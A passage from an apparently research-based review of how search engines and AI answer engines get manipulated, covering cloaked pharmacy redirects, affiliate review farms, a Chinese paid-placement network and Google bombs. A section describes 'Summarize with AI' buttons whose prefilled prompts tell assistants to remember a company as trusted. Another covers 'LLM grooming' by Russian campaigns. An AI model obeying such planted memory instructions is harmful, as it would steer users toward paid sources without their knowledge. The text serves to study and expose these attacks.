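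The success rates range from about two in 1,000 for ordinary spam to nearly one in three for invented topics, partly because the attackers had different goals. Chen and colleagues' spam sites had to compete with other pages about trending topics or illegal goods, and most failed at the search stage. For many of the invented topics, the planted page was the only close match.

The host explains another part of the results. Liu and colleagues' WordPress posts used the same kind of text as their successful posts elsewhere, and Guerra and colleagues' pages on unsubmitted sites were as polished as those on the established domain, but both sets failed completely. An ordinary-looking page therefore needs a host that search systems already visit, however good its text is.

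These failures also cast doubt on whether AI search resists spam by recognising deception, because harmless-looking pages on obscure sites did no better than the spam. The systems may have been drawing on other sites, in which case a deceptive page on a popular host would be much more likely to get through. Guerra and colleagues found that models sometimes warned that a claim had thin support, but gave no such warning in nearly three-quarters of cases.

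Guerra and colleagues varied the topic, the host and some features of the page, but all their pages were polished articles about data voids, so their experiment can't show how crude spam would have done on the same sites, or how the articles would have done against well-established pages. The three studies also used different systems and measures of success. A spam site counted as a success only if it appeared among the final sources, while an invented topic in Liu and colleagues' replication also counted if an answer repeated one of its markers without a link.

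### What an invented topic can't show

Researchers use invented topics because they can trace any mention back to their own page, and because few people outside the study are likely to come across the false claim. But an invented topic also removes the main obstacles a manipulator usually faces. There are no better pages to outrank, and the model has learned nothing in training that contradicts the claim.

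The forger in Millbrook faces a harder task because the water company has already published its own measurements. An AI system that finds the forged report will probably find the real one too. The 78% success rate was for pages about imaginary subjects, so it can't be used to predict which report the system would accept.

The debate about programmers comes closest to this situation, because people had already written a great deal about it. Over a week, only 16 of roughly 335 responses on that topic cited the planted articles, and only three of the responses that followed a platform's first citation repeated a marker. Even so, the made-up statistic supported one side of an open argument rather than contradicting an established fact, which might be harder.

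Comparing an invented topic with a well-covered one also wouldn't isolate the effect of existing coverage because, as Guerra and colleagues point out, success varied greatly even among their data voids. Their page about green jackets always appeared, while one about the return of infrared file transfer between phones never did, although both were on the established domain. If a false claim about vaccines failed to appear, nobody could tell whether existing coverage was the reason.

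A fair test would keep the topic the same and change only the amount of reliable information about it. Researchers can't remove what people have already written about vaccines, and adding false claims could hurt someone. They could instead publish a false page about an invented topic, then add accurate pages one at a time to see how many it takes to push the false page out of the answers. This would measure competition between pages, but not the effect of what a model learned about a real subject in training.

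## Commercial manipulation measured in the wild

Field tests show that pages planted by researchers can reach AI answers. To learn whether sellers also plant pages, and on what scale, other researchers have collected the pages that sellers publish and traced who benefits.

### Hacked sites and drug searches

Unlicensed pharmacies can't easily buy search advertising, and their sites have little reputation. *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, by Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, describes an attack that many of them used around 2010 to exploit the reputation of other sites. The attacker breaks into a well-ranked site, often through outdated blogging software, and installs a form of cloaking. A search engine's crawler gets the original page plus drug phrases and links. Someone who clicks through from a drug search goes straight to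 a pharmacy. Everyone else, including the site's owner, sees the normal page.

Researchers sent Google 218 drug-related queries a day and saved up to 64 results for each. Between April and October 2010, 32% of the addresses they collected led to hacked pages that redirected searchers. The results came from 23,042 domains, only nine of which belonged to pharmacies known to be legitimate. The queries were based on phrases that hacked pages were promoting, so the share of hacked results for drug searches in general may have been lower.

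University sites were especially valuable to the attackers. Sites ending in .edu made up 6% of the hacked sites but accounted for 35% of the attack's total visibility, a measure that weighted higher search positions more heavily. The median hacked site kept redirecting searchers for 47 days, compared with 113 days for the median .edu site.

A second study, *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014), followed the attack until September 2013. Redirecting pages grew from about 30% of results in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012. Only 26 of the 218 queries were clearly searches for illegal drugs, and redirecting pages dominated the results even for harmless queries such as "prozac side effects".

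Google's countermeasures had little lasting effect. A ranking update in February 2011 cut the share of redirecting results by 2.3 percentage points, but the share rose by 15.5 points between April and June. Google then stopped telling websites what their visitors had searched for, which should have prevented the attackers' code from recognising drug searches, but the share rose by another 9.9 points.

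Redirects began to decline only after Firefox, Safari and Chrome switched to encrypted search, between July 2012 and January 2013. Leontiadis and colleagues think the switch may have broken the simpler redirects, but they don't claim to have shown it. Direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common as redirects declined, so some sellers had probably just changed methods.

Faster clean-up had a similar result. The median time to fix a hacked site or drop it from the results fell from about 30 days to about 15, but the number of hacked sites per 100 results rose from about one to nearly four. The researchers recommended targeting "traffic brokers", the servers that pass visitors from hacked sites to pharmacies. The brokers stayed online longer than the hacked sites, and a few hosting networks carried much of their traffic.

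### Product reviews written to rank

Many product-review sites earn a commission through affiliate links when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. They can earn more by ranking higher, whether or not they test the products, and they don't need to hack anything to do it.

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, studied these reviews from October 2022 to September 2023. About every two weeks, they saved the top 20 results for each of 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. For comparison, they ran the same queries through a plain word-matching engine on a collection of 200 million popular web pages.

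Most of the high-ranking reviews on the commercial search engines used affiliate links, but only a small portion of reviews in the wider collection did. Pages nearer the top had more affiliate links on average. They were also longer, more repetitive and easier to read, which Bevendorff and colleagues interpret as signs of mass-produced text.

Some of the correlations are almost perfect, such as −0.98 between rank position and length, but they are based on averages for each of 20 positions. Individual pages vary so much that these features can't predict where any one page will rank. The text measures are also a crude guide to quality, since a plain, repetitive page can contain honest test results and an honest tester can earn commissions.

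Even people had trouble identifying content farms. When two of the researchers independently classified the most common sites, they disagreed seven times about whether a site was a magazine or a content farm, and five times about whether it was a content farm or spam.

Google's updates during the year reduced the spam only temporarily. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* compares the pattern to a game of Whac-A-Mole. One year of data can't settle whether Google is getting worse, because it includes no results from the time when Google was supposedly better.

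### From two paid articles to a network

The "best product" list has since become a way to reach AI answer engines. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a commercial network in China that publishes such lists for paying clients. The researchers paid a GEO company to publish two articles promoting a fictitious firm. The articles appeared on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and on 360kuai, a news platform. The researchers started their search for the network from the accounts that published them.

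The method relies on the fact that a paid article has to name the client. The researchers' software collected an account's other articles, and a language model picked out the names of likely clients. The software then searched the platforms for those names to find more accounts. It accepted an account into the network if the account had posted since the start of 2025 and met at least one of three conditions:

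- It had promoted at least two of the clients.
- It shared a title, or a very similar one, with another account promoting the same client.
- It had posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

The software then searched the accepted accounts for more client names. It eventually accepted 3,755 accounts on Bilibili, 360kuai and Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu. The researchers collected articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 that were genuine news outlets. The remaining 1,985 accounts had published 466,357 articles that the researchers classified as paid promotion, which they call placements.

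To check the membership rule, a person labelled 72 Bilibili accounts without seeing the software's reasons. The rule had accepted 65 of them, and 60 of those belonged to the network, for a precision of 92.3%. Accepting all 72 would have given a precision of 90%, because only seven were ordinary accounts. The rule wrongly accepted five of those seven. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the rule excludes ordinary writers, and the first condition looks loose enough to include a hobbyist who has reviewed two small brands.

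The number of placements is also an estimate. Only 11% name an identified client in the title, and the researchers inferred the rest from the title's format, a text classifier or the account's history. A human checker agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles. The true total could be higher, because the search probably reached only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts it could have found by client name. The researchers treat all this as one operation, but following client names could have joined separate businesses, because a client may hire several agencies.

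The evidence of coordination is stronger than the evidence about any one account. In a typical case, when one Bilibili account promoted a client, another account promoted it in the same week 61.5% of the time, compared with 29.4% if the timing had been random. Some pairs of accounts on different platforms regularly published the same titles, a median of 32 minutes apart. One title template, for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times across 215 accounts.

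### What the network sells

The clients mostly sell ordinary things. With major brands excluded, consumer goods made up 36% of placements, health products 17%, financial services 14%, and beauty and education 13% each. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mainly gambling, sex and other illicit trades, with ordinary commerce making up at most about a fifth.

The network favours lists that answer a shopper's question, such as which brand of liver-support tablets is best, and rank the client first. On the main group of Bilibili accounts, these lists grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese AI assistants were adding web search. Most of the growth came from new accounts, and older accounts hardly changed what they wrote.

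Few people read these accounts directly. Their names suggest news outlets or experts, but the median Bilibili account has nine followers. Publishing for so few people would make little commercial sense unless search engines and AI assistants were also finding the articles.

### What the AI assistants cited

Tang and colleagues then asked nine AI assistants for recommendations in nine product and service categories that the network targets. They counted the network's pages among those cited in three ways. The strict count includes only pages written by a network account. The extended count adds pages with a matching title or byline, to catch copies on other sites. The broad count adds any page that names the client, including independent news coverage. The table shows the network's share of cited pages under each count, for all nine assistants together and for five individually, including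 Metaso, a Chinese AI search engine.

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |

The study concludes that every assistant cited the network's articles, but for ChatGPT this depends entirely on the broad count, where all of its citations might be to independent coverage. The ChatGPT tests also used two old models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Wenxin cited the network most, largely because it often cites Baijiahao.

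The researchers chose questions that the network was trying to influence, so these percentages don't describe AI answers in general. Someone who asks about the causes of the First World War is unlikely to encounter the network's material.

### Why the figures don't measure an effect

In a separate test, Tang and colleagues asked eight assistants one shopping question for each of 14 clients with long-running campaigns. The answers named the client 52% of the time and a leading brand outside the network 68% of the time. With only 14 questions, this 16-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the plausible range runs from the client being 37 points behind the leading brand to 7 points ahead.

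The small brands were named about half the time, but nobody knows how often they would have been named without the placements. A bicycle maker with good products and plenty of real reviews might appear in AI answers anyway, and might also have the money to buy promotion. Comparing it with the market leader doesn't help, because the leader differs in size, sales and press coverage. It would be better to compare it with similar brands that bought no placements, and best to run an experiment in which the brands to promote are chosen at random.

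The same problem affects the finding that answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it and 15% of the time when none did. Placements could produce that difference, but so could ordinary fame, which puts a brand on more pages and makes a model more likely to mention it.

Clients with more placements didn't appear more often, either among the 14 clients or in a further test of 40. They would be expected to if placements were the main influence. How often clients appeared depended on the category. Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories, including exam preparation, and at most 17% of the time in four, including cat food. The placements may still have had some effect, since a few might be enough, or struggling brands might buy the most. The $14 purchase described earlier gives clearer evidence of cause, but not for a real brand.

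### How the network reacted to exposure

In March 2026, a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast used ranked lists to expose GEO services. The number of Bilibili accounts publishing placements each month did not fall afterwards. But the share of placements with titles promising a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with titles phrased as a shopper's question rose from 14% to 22%.

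One bicycle brand's campaign continued to use rankings for months. It posted 1,185 articles from 188 accounts, often describing a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. In the first days of September, 71 of 80 new articles used formats other than rankings. Many warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then explained where the client "really" stood. Most of the accounts that posted these articles had been publishing the rankings in August.

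The change roughly coincided with a regulator's bulletin against GEO marketing, but the titles don't show whether the network was evading enforcement or its clients had asked for something new. Either way, a filter trained on ranked lists would have missed most of the new articles. Tang and colleagues recommend looking for coordinated accounts rather than suspicious text, because the shared templates and synchronised posting continued after the format changed.

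### Fake support numbers

Scammers publish fake customer-service numbers under a real company's name to catch people searching for help. The scam is older than AI answers. AARP, an American organisation for older people, describes a New York man who searched for Facebook support after his account was hacked and reached an impostor who charged him a fee. AARP says criminals also buy advertisements to put their fake sites at the top of search results.

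Gizmodo reports that the security company Aurascape found scammers getting their phone numbers into answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Tech Edition's *Google’s AI results show fake support numbers, raising scam concerns* (2025) describes another case, in which the owner of a real-estate firm looked up the cruise line Royal Caribbean's number in an AI Overview. The OECD incident record *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* lists similar fraud through Google's and OpenAI's systems and reports that users lost money, although its summary is AI-generated.

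Phone numbers suit this kind of manipulation well. A scammer's number works as soon as an answer displays it, so the searcher doesn't have to visit a page whose address or design might look suspicious. A company that publishes no support line also leaves a data void that anyone can fill with a fake number.

How often AI Overviews show fake support numbers is unknown. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026), which draws on Wired's reporting, says they often do, but neither that article nor the individual cases provide a rate. Researchers could estimate one by searching for the support numbers of several hundred companies and checking each answer against the company's own site.

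### Instructions hidden in a button

Another technique changes what one person's AI assistant remembers instead of changing search rankings. Many assistants store facts and preferences between conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies exploiting this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, the instruction can influence its answers weeks later, when the visitor may have forgotten clicking the button.

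Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links that appeared in email traffic. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. A health service asked assistants to remember it as a source of expertise, and a financial blog asked to be their first choice for cryptocurrency questions. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons are freely available.

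These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. Its examples of ruined investors and misled parents are hypothetical.

The technique would also be hard to study from outside. Auditors usually send questions from a fresh account with an empty memory, so they would miss the manipulation even if thousands of users had clicked. Users can check for themselves by reading the list of saved memories, if their assistant has one.

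### When promotion harms information integrity

Advertising is a normal part of buying and selling, and readers can discount a bicycle maker's praise for its own bicycles if they know who wrote it. Promotion harms information integrity when it hides its source, as with the unnamed filter firm in Millbrook, even if the product is excellent.

AI answers can make the problem worse by citing copies of the same text as if they were independent sources. In one answer, Wenxin repeated the "one king and four queens" hierarchy and cited two pages that shared a 2,630-character passage. A reader would see two sources for what was probably one piece of writing. Checking the citations against the answer wouldn't reveal this, because both pages support it. Google's AI Overviews handled the same subject better, naming an established rival as king and attributing the client's title to commercial promotion.

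Misleading recommendations are more dangerous for health products than for bicycles, where a misled buyer usually ends up with a slightly worse purchase. A bad health recommendation can injure someone or delay treatment, and few buyers can test the claim themselves. One page that an assistant cited ranked a brand of quercetin, a dietary supplement, first for a "lung-clearing effect 87% ahead" of its rivals. Another advised patients with fatty livers to choose a brand with clear clinical data, gave the client as the example and urged them to keep taking it. The hacked pharmacy results also displaced the health sites and licensed pharmacies that searchers needed.

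Financial promotion can be just as costly, but Tang and colleagues found that public regulatory records offer a partial safeguard. When they asked assistants whether a stock-advice company was reliable, 20% of the answers cited a network article defending it, but 19 of the 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised the company. A supplement maker that no regulator has investigated has no such record, and a search may find mostly the brand's own articles.

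## Political manipulation traced to its makers

The commercial network in China used thousands of accounts with misleading names, but many early political campaigns to manipulate search results operated openly. Bloggers announced the target, published the links and asked their readers to join in.

### Google bombs

In September 2003 Dick Gephardt, a Democrat running for US president, called George W. Bush a "miserable failure". The next month a blogger named George Johnston urged others to link those two words to Bush's biography on the White House website. By early December, according to the fact-checking site Snopes, the biography was Google's top result for the phrase, which appeared nowhere on the page.

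This trick, called a Google bomb, exploits the weight that search engines give to the wording of links. Few other pages had links that said "miserable failure", so the bloggers had almost no competition. Tatum (2005), in *Deconstructing Google bombs*, sorted links to the biography from about 1,000 websites. Government sites accounted for 43% and linked to it in the ordinary way. Another 43% were blogs and personal pages, most of them taking part in a Google bomb. Tatum also assigned the technique to an undergraduate class, and the students got a library project's website to rank first for "issues that matter".

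Google bombs were more mockery than deception. Someone who searched for "miserable failure" got an accurate official page and probably understood the joke. Conservative bloggers retaliated by linking the phrase to Michael Moore, Jimmy Carter and Hillary Clinton. Others used the technique to push a bad source down. In 2004 an antisemitic site ranked first for "Jew", and Google refused to remove it by hand. Bloggers linked the word to Wikipedia's article, which took first place within about a month.

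Some people wrongly concluded that Google itself was politically biased. Mayer (2005), in *Googlebombing 'failure'*, wrote on Google's behalf that users had complained of such bias, and that the company was reluctant to change results by hand. In January 2007, Moulton and Carattini (2007), in *A quick word about Googlebombs*, announced an algorithm that would usually return articles about the prank instead of its target. They gave the same misunderstanding as the reason for the change, which they described as small because there were fewer than a hundred well-known Google bombs.

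The fix wasn't perfect, and in January 2009 Barack Obama's White House page appeared in Google's results for "failure", possibly because the White House website redirected Bush's old page to it. In *The Battle for the 2008 US Congressional Elections on the Web*, Metaxas and Mustafaraj took the episode as a sign that human editors had been defusing Googlebombs. Google's explanation, given by Cutts in *Detecting Googlebombs*, was that the company had rerun its algorithm in December 2008 and the algorithm had failed to flag the word.

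### Searches for a candidate's name

Before the congressional elections of November 2006, Chris Bowers of the liberal blog MyDD tried to influence what voters found when they searched for Republican candidates. According to MediaPost's *Dem Bloggers Ready 'Google Bomb' Campaign*, he posted the code for 52 links to news articles and Wikipedia entries about scandals involving the candidates. He asked other bloggers to copy the links, with each candidate's name as the link text. CIO Insight's *"Google Bombing" Gets Political* (2006) reports that both sides were soon using the tactic.

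Bowers told the New York Times that he wanted real news reports from sources that people in each district trusted (Zeller, *A New Campaign Tactic*). A voter who clicked on one would probably have read something true. But the voter would not have known that a candidate's opponents had picked the article and worked to raise its ranking, and might have thought it ranked high because it was important.

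It is hard to say whether any of this worked. Zeller, in *Gaming the Search Engine, in a Political Season*, wrote that it had "somewhat" and pointed to the progress MyDD was tracking publicly. Metaxas and Mustafaraj consider the effect impossible to measure because nobody kept a comprehensive archive of the web from that time.

For the 2008 elections, the researchers collected their own data by searching Google for every candidate in 59 closely contested races, from June until the election, and saving the top 20 results. The candidate's campaign site, official congressional site and Wikipedia article together held 97% of first places, 94% of second places and almost 70% of all places in the top five. The order hardly changed over 24 weeks. Only 14 of the 40 most influential political blogs of 2004 appeared, and they supplied less than 1% of the results.

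The Republican candidate for the Senate in Louisiana was the exception. A page attacking him rose from eighth place in early June to second in mid-August and stayed there, behind his Wikipedia article. Metaxas and Mustafaraj traced the attack page's support to links from liberal bloggers.

By 2008, using links to manipulate search results for a candidate's name had probably become harder but was still possible. Google's 2007 algorithm may not explain why the results were stable that year, since it was designed for pranks on obscure phrases, not searches for candidates' names. Metaxas and Mustafaraj also knew of no open campaign in 2008 like the one in 2006, so few people may have tried. In the one race where they found bloggers linking heavily to a hostile page, that page reached second place in the search results.

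In December 2009, Google began placing recent tweets near the top of its results, which created a new way to manipulate them. *The Fake News Spreading Plague* (Mustafaraj and Metaxas, 2017) describes how activists used this against Martha Coakley, the Democratic candidate in the January 2010 special Senate election in Massachusetts. They posted the same messages repeatedly, which would annoy their followers but kept the messages recent enough for Google to display. Google later withdrew the feature for a few years. When tweets returned, a search for a person showed that person's own tweets instead of strangers' tweets about them.

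In the same race, nine anonymous Twitter accounts spread outright deception. The accounts were created within 15 minutes of each other and sent 929 tweets in 138 minutes. The tweets all linked to a website registered that day, which used a speech out of context to claim that Coakley opposed letting Catholics work in emergency rooms. A quarter of the 573 recipients passed the message on. They had 61,732 followers in total, but nobody knows how many of those followers read it.

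### Junk news and the searches that led to it

Activists like Bowers wanted to influence one election, but other publishers want a steady political readership, which can also bring in advertising revenue. *Disinformation optimised* (Bradshaw, 2019) studied 29 "junk news" websites, defined as sites that fail at least three of five tests on professional standards, emotional style, credibility, bias and the imitation of real news outlets. These were the junk news sites people shared most on social media around the 2018 US midterm elections, and most leaned to the right.

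SpyFu, a company that tracks search rankings for marketers, gave her all 88,662 search terms it had recorded for which one of the sites appeared in Google's top 50 between January 2016 and March 2019. Only two of the sites had bought advertisements on Google, with poor returns. One of them, cnsnews.com, averaged about 600 clicks a month from advertisements and 146,000 from ordinary results.

In Bradshaw's table, Breitbart ranked first for 1,006 terms, the Daily Caller for 957 and ZeroHedge for 807, together about 60% of all first places. Many of these terms were brand searches such as "breitbart", entered by people who already wanted that site. The site is the right result for such a search, so a count of first places greatly overstates how much manipulation there was.

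The more worrying first places were in data voids, for terms such as "Obama illegal alien" and "gun control myths". Most didn't last. The few terms outside the brand searches that held first place for more than 30 weeks included "vz58 vs. ak47", which compares two rifles, and "google ddrive", a misspelling of Google Drive that a political site is unlikely to have targeted. SpyFu's data record where a site appeared, but don't show which terms its editors targeted and which it ranked for by accident.

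From August 2017, after Google had announced changes to its ranking, the number of search terms that led to these sites fell sharply, while eight mainstream news sites gained slowly. Google probably caused the fall, because a general change in what people searched for, or in how SpyFu collected its data, should have affected both groups. The fall may even have been steeper than it looks, because Bradshaw chose sites that were still popular in 2018 and so would have missed any that Google's changes had made unpopular by then. After almost a year, the leading junk sites recovered part of their loss but stayed well below their 2016 level.

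### Telling people what to search for

A publisher whose pages don't rank well for a popular query can persuade people to search for a different phrase. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi has studied how American conservative media figures and politicians do this. *Data Voids and Echo Chambers* (Tripodi and Moeller, 2025), a written version of one of her talks, describes two steps. In "keyword curation", a group chooses a phrase and publishes pages tagged with it. In "strategic signaling", podcasters, broadcasters and politicians repeat the phrase to their audiences. These steps fit the data voids that Golebiewski and boyd call strategic new terms.

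The speakers then tell listeners to do their own research rather than trust the media or the speakers themselves. Few other sources use the phrase, so a listener who searches for it finds content that the speaker's side has already published. This feels like independent confirmation to the listener, although the same circle supplied both the search phrase and the results. Tripodi compares this to the "IKEA effect", the finding that people value furniture more when they have assembled it themselves. The comparison is plausible, but the furniture research didn't measure what people believe after a search.

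Her main example is "stop the steal", the slogan of those who claimed that Democrats had stolen the 2020 presidential election. Google's data show that searches for the phrase rose slightly before the 2016 election and again around the 2018 midterms, then peaked just before the 2020 vote. They spiked again just before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In the days before the attack, Google completed "stop the" with "steal rally", and the results directed people to the nearest rally.

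Tripodi says the years of repetition "trick" search. The early rises fit the idea that people prepared the phrase long before most of the public heard it. By January 2021, though, many people were looking for those rallies, so Google's suggestion may have accurately predicted what they wanted. The volumes also include searches by journalists and opponents.

Tripodi's fieldwork in libraries shows how much wording can steer a search even when nobody gives the searcher the terms. She and a student sat down with 52 people at five libraries in North Carolina, using a laptop with no user profile. They asked each person to imagine a friend considering an abortion, say whether they would support the decision, and search for information to help. Nearly everyone who would support it typed "Planned Parenthood", or "abortion" and a place name. People who wouldn't support it searched for a wide range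 of things, including adoption and counselling.

The wording mattered for the supporters too. Searches for "Planned Parenthood near me" found the nearest clinic, while many of the top results for "abortion near me" were crisis pregnancy centres, which don't provide abortions and try to talk women out of having one. So people's opinions do shape their queries, and a small change in wording can lead to very different results. The library sessions didn't test whether people who hear a phrase from a speaker go home and search for it.

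### Thirty million links

Williams and Carley (2023), in *Search engine manipulation to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda*, looked for a modern version of the link farm. They studied seven websites that the US State Department had identified as Kremlin-backed proxies, which they call pseudo-think-tanks because the sites mix news, research and propaganda for Western readers. They compared these sites with eight think tanks each from Russia, Western Europe and the American right, using September 2022 data from Ahrefs, a commercial database of web links.

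| Group | Incoming links | Average Google position |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-think-tanks (7) | 30.8 million | 34 |
| American (8) | 14.1 million | 7 |
| European (8) | 4.6 million | 11 |
| Russian (8) | 1.0 million | 35 |

The positions are averages over the search phrases for which each group ranked best. One pseudo-think-tank, Global Research, had 22.1 million incoming links, more than all 24 genuine think tanks combined. Two websites supplied 43% of Global Research's links. The larger source, Distinctionsmatter, linked to it 6.6 million times and had no contact details, named author or advertisements. Williams and Carley concluded that 13 of the 15 sites with the most outgoing links appeared to exist either to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda or to raise the rank of pro-Kremlin pages.

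They infer that intent from what the sites look like, and don't identify anyone who ran them. A missing author and millions of links to one outlet are suspicious, but a sincere supporter with a large blog could innocently produce as many links. If a blog has 100,000 pages and each one lists the same favourite sites in its sidebar, every site on the list gains 100,000 links.

Something like this probably explains one of their own examples. To find think tanks that the same sites promoted, they calculated an overlap for each pair:

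O(u, v) = Σ min(uᵢ, vᵢ)

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the numbers of links from website i to think tanks u and v. A blog that links to one of them 100 times and the other 3 times adds 3 to the total. The measure connected pseudo-think-tanks with respectable American ones, partly because one anti-Islamic blog had linked about 102,200 times each to the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute and the pseudo-think-tank New Eastern Outlook. The near-identical counts suggest that the blog repeated a fixed list of links on every page. They also show that receiving many links is not evidence that a think tank ordered them.

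The links don't seem to have improved the pseudo-think-tanks' rankings much. Williams and Carley suggest that Google was penalising these sites, but a penalty isn't needed to explain the results in the table. The Russian think tanks ranked just as badly with a thirtieth of the links, as one would expect if Google simply ignored worthless links.

The propagandists had more success with data voids. Katehon, another of the seven, got over 99% of its links from low-quality sites, yet one of its articles ranked in the top three on Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and Yandex for an antisemitic phrase about the Rothschild family. A follow-up study of the same networks, *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (2025), distinguishes attempts to influence a narrative from attempts to raise a website's authority. In those terms, Katehon's article succeeded in influencing a narrative even though attempts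 to raise the site's authority had largely failed.

### Insiders and leaked plans

Testimony from people who took part is far better evidence of intent than link counts. In 2014, Vitaly Bespalov went to work for the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that a US grand jury later indicted for interfering in American elections. Williams and Carley cite an NBC News interview in which he described rewriting articles about Ukraine all day, keeping about 70% of each text but changing words such as "terrorist" to "militia". He said the purpose was to get the articles to the top of search results.

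Leaked documents describe a similar method in a more recent Russian campaign. According to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, citing Bloomberg, the campaign had already created about 200,000 web pages. Each month its staff were to edit 100 articles to improve their visibility in search engines and use the edited material for "training" six AI platforms. This is LLM grooming, the practice of flooding the web with claims in the hope that language models will learn or retrieve them. The research organisation ISD describes another Russia-aligned operation, the Pravda network, which republishes pro-Russian content across dozens of subdomains.

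The leaked plans also included fake think tanks. One, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", republished articles from reputable publications with altered conclusions. For example, it summarised an energy report by the French Institute of International Relations and added that Europe faced a severe political and economic crisis. Such changes are harder to catch than an invented story because most of the text is sound and the named source is real.

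Some state publishers operate openly, so nobody needs to trace their pages. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Winning the Web* (2022) reports that Chinese state-funded outlets did well in search results about Xinjiang and COVID-19. But it is less clear that these outlets manipulated the rankings, since an outlet can rank well for a subject by publishing a lot about it, without faking any signal.

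The leaked Russian documents state a purpose and a quantity of work, so they are better evidence of intent than any pattern of links. They are weak evidence of results, because people who run such campaigns have to justify their budgets, and "200,000 pages" sounds impressive whether or not anyone has read them. At 100 articles a month, the staff could have polished only a tiny fraction of those pages. A target of six AI platforms a month also doesn't show that any platform repeated the material. Someone would have to query the platforms and check their answers for the altered conclusions.

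## Audits and browsing records: what searchers are shown

Leaked plans and suspicious links show that people try to manipulate search, but not whether this changes what searchers see. Audits and browsing records are better evidence of that.

### Choosing the questions

An auditor picks the systems, writes the queries and sets a rule for grading the results. Auditors usually use fresh accounts so that earlier searches don't affect the results. They also usually repeat each query, because results vary.

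Much of an audit's result depends on which queries it uses. Two audits of searches about Millbrook's water could both be accurate and still produce different results. The query "is Millbrook tap water safe" would probably turn up the water company's page, while "why is the mayor hiding the Millbrook lead results" would be more likely to turn up the forger's.

In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders reported the results of asking six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Three produced full summaries with links, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The test helps show whether chatbots respect sanctions, but gives little evidence of what they tell people who don't ask for those outlets.

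Auditors can keep their questions fixed or adapt them to look for the worst answers. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put a fixed list of more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They found both slow drifts and sudden shifts in the answers. Some of the shifts matched no announced update, so an audit from a single day can go out of date without anyone noticing. Auditors using a fixed list also can't follow up on a weakness they find. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) combines the two approaches for the US elections, with 15 ordinary voter questions and, for each state, five adversarial ones about disputed claims.

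### Conspiracy theories and candidates on conventional search

Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2022), in *Where the Earth Is Flat and 9/11 Is an Inside Job*, compared Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and Yandex. In March and May 2021, their software imitated people searching for "flat earth", "new world order", "qanon", "9/11", "illuminati" and "george soros" from two places in the United States and one in Britain.

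Every engine except Google consistently returned pages promoting conspiracy theories among its top results, though the share varied by query. Most of these pages came from social media or from sites devoted to conspiracy theories. Yahoo and DuckDuckGo draw on Bing, so their results aren't independent of Bing's. Most Americans who made these searches would have used Google, which did best.

An earlier audit, *The Matter of Chance* (Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa, 2021), examined six search engines' results on the 2020 US presidential primaries, using queries such as "us elections" and "joe biden". Results differed substantially between engines, and some engines favoured different kinds of source for different candidates. Identical simulated users of the same engine also got different results, so whether a searcher saw some pages depended on chance alone.

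### What people see and what they open

These audits used invented searchers, but Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) studied real ones in *Users Choose to Engage with More Partisan News than They Are Exposed to on Google Search*, published in Nature. Around the US elections of 2018 and 2020, volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the results Google showed them, the ones they followed, and the other sites they visited.

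In both years, the news sites people opened were more often unreliable and closer to their own politics than the ones Google had shown them. Robertson and colleagues concluded that people encountered partisan and unreliable news more because of their own choices than because of Google's ranking.

This is good evidence against the idea that Google was pushing most users towards junk news, but it doesn't rule out manipulation of particular searches. An average across all searches would hide a false page that ranked first for one rare query. The researchers also rated whole websites, so their ratings would miss a planted comment on a respectable site. And people choose their search terms before Google ranks anything, so a politician who supplies a phrase can influence both what they see and what they open.

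Readers of an AI answer take in a page's claims without choosing to open the page, so the difference between what they are shown and what they choose to read mostly disappears.

### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute over chatbot audits concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites unconnected with the older Pravda.ru. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, describes about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. The network began in April 2022. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, says TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs it. The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages.

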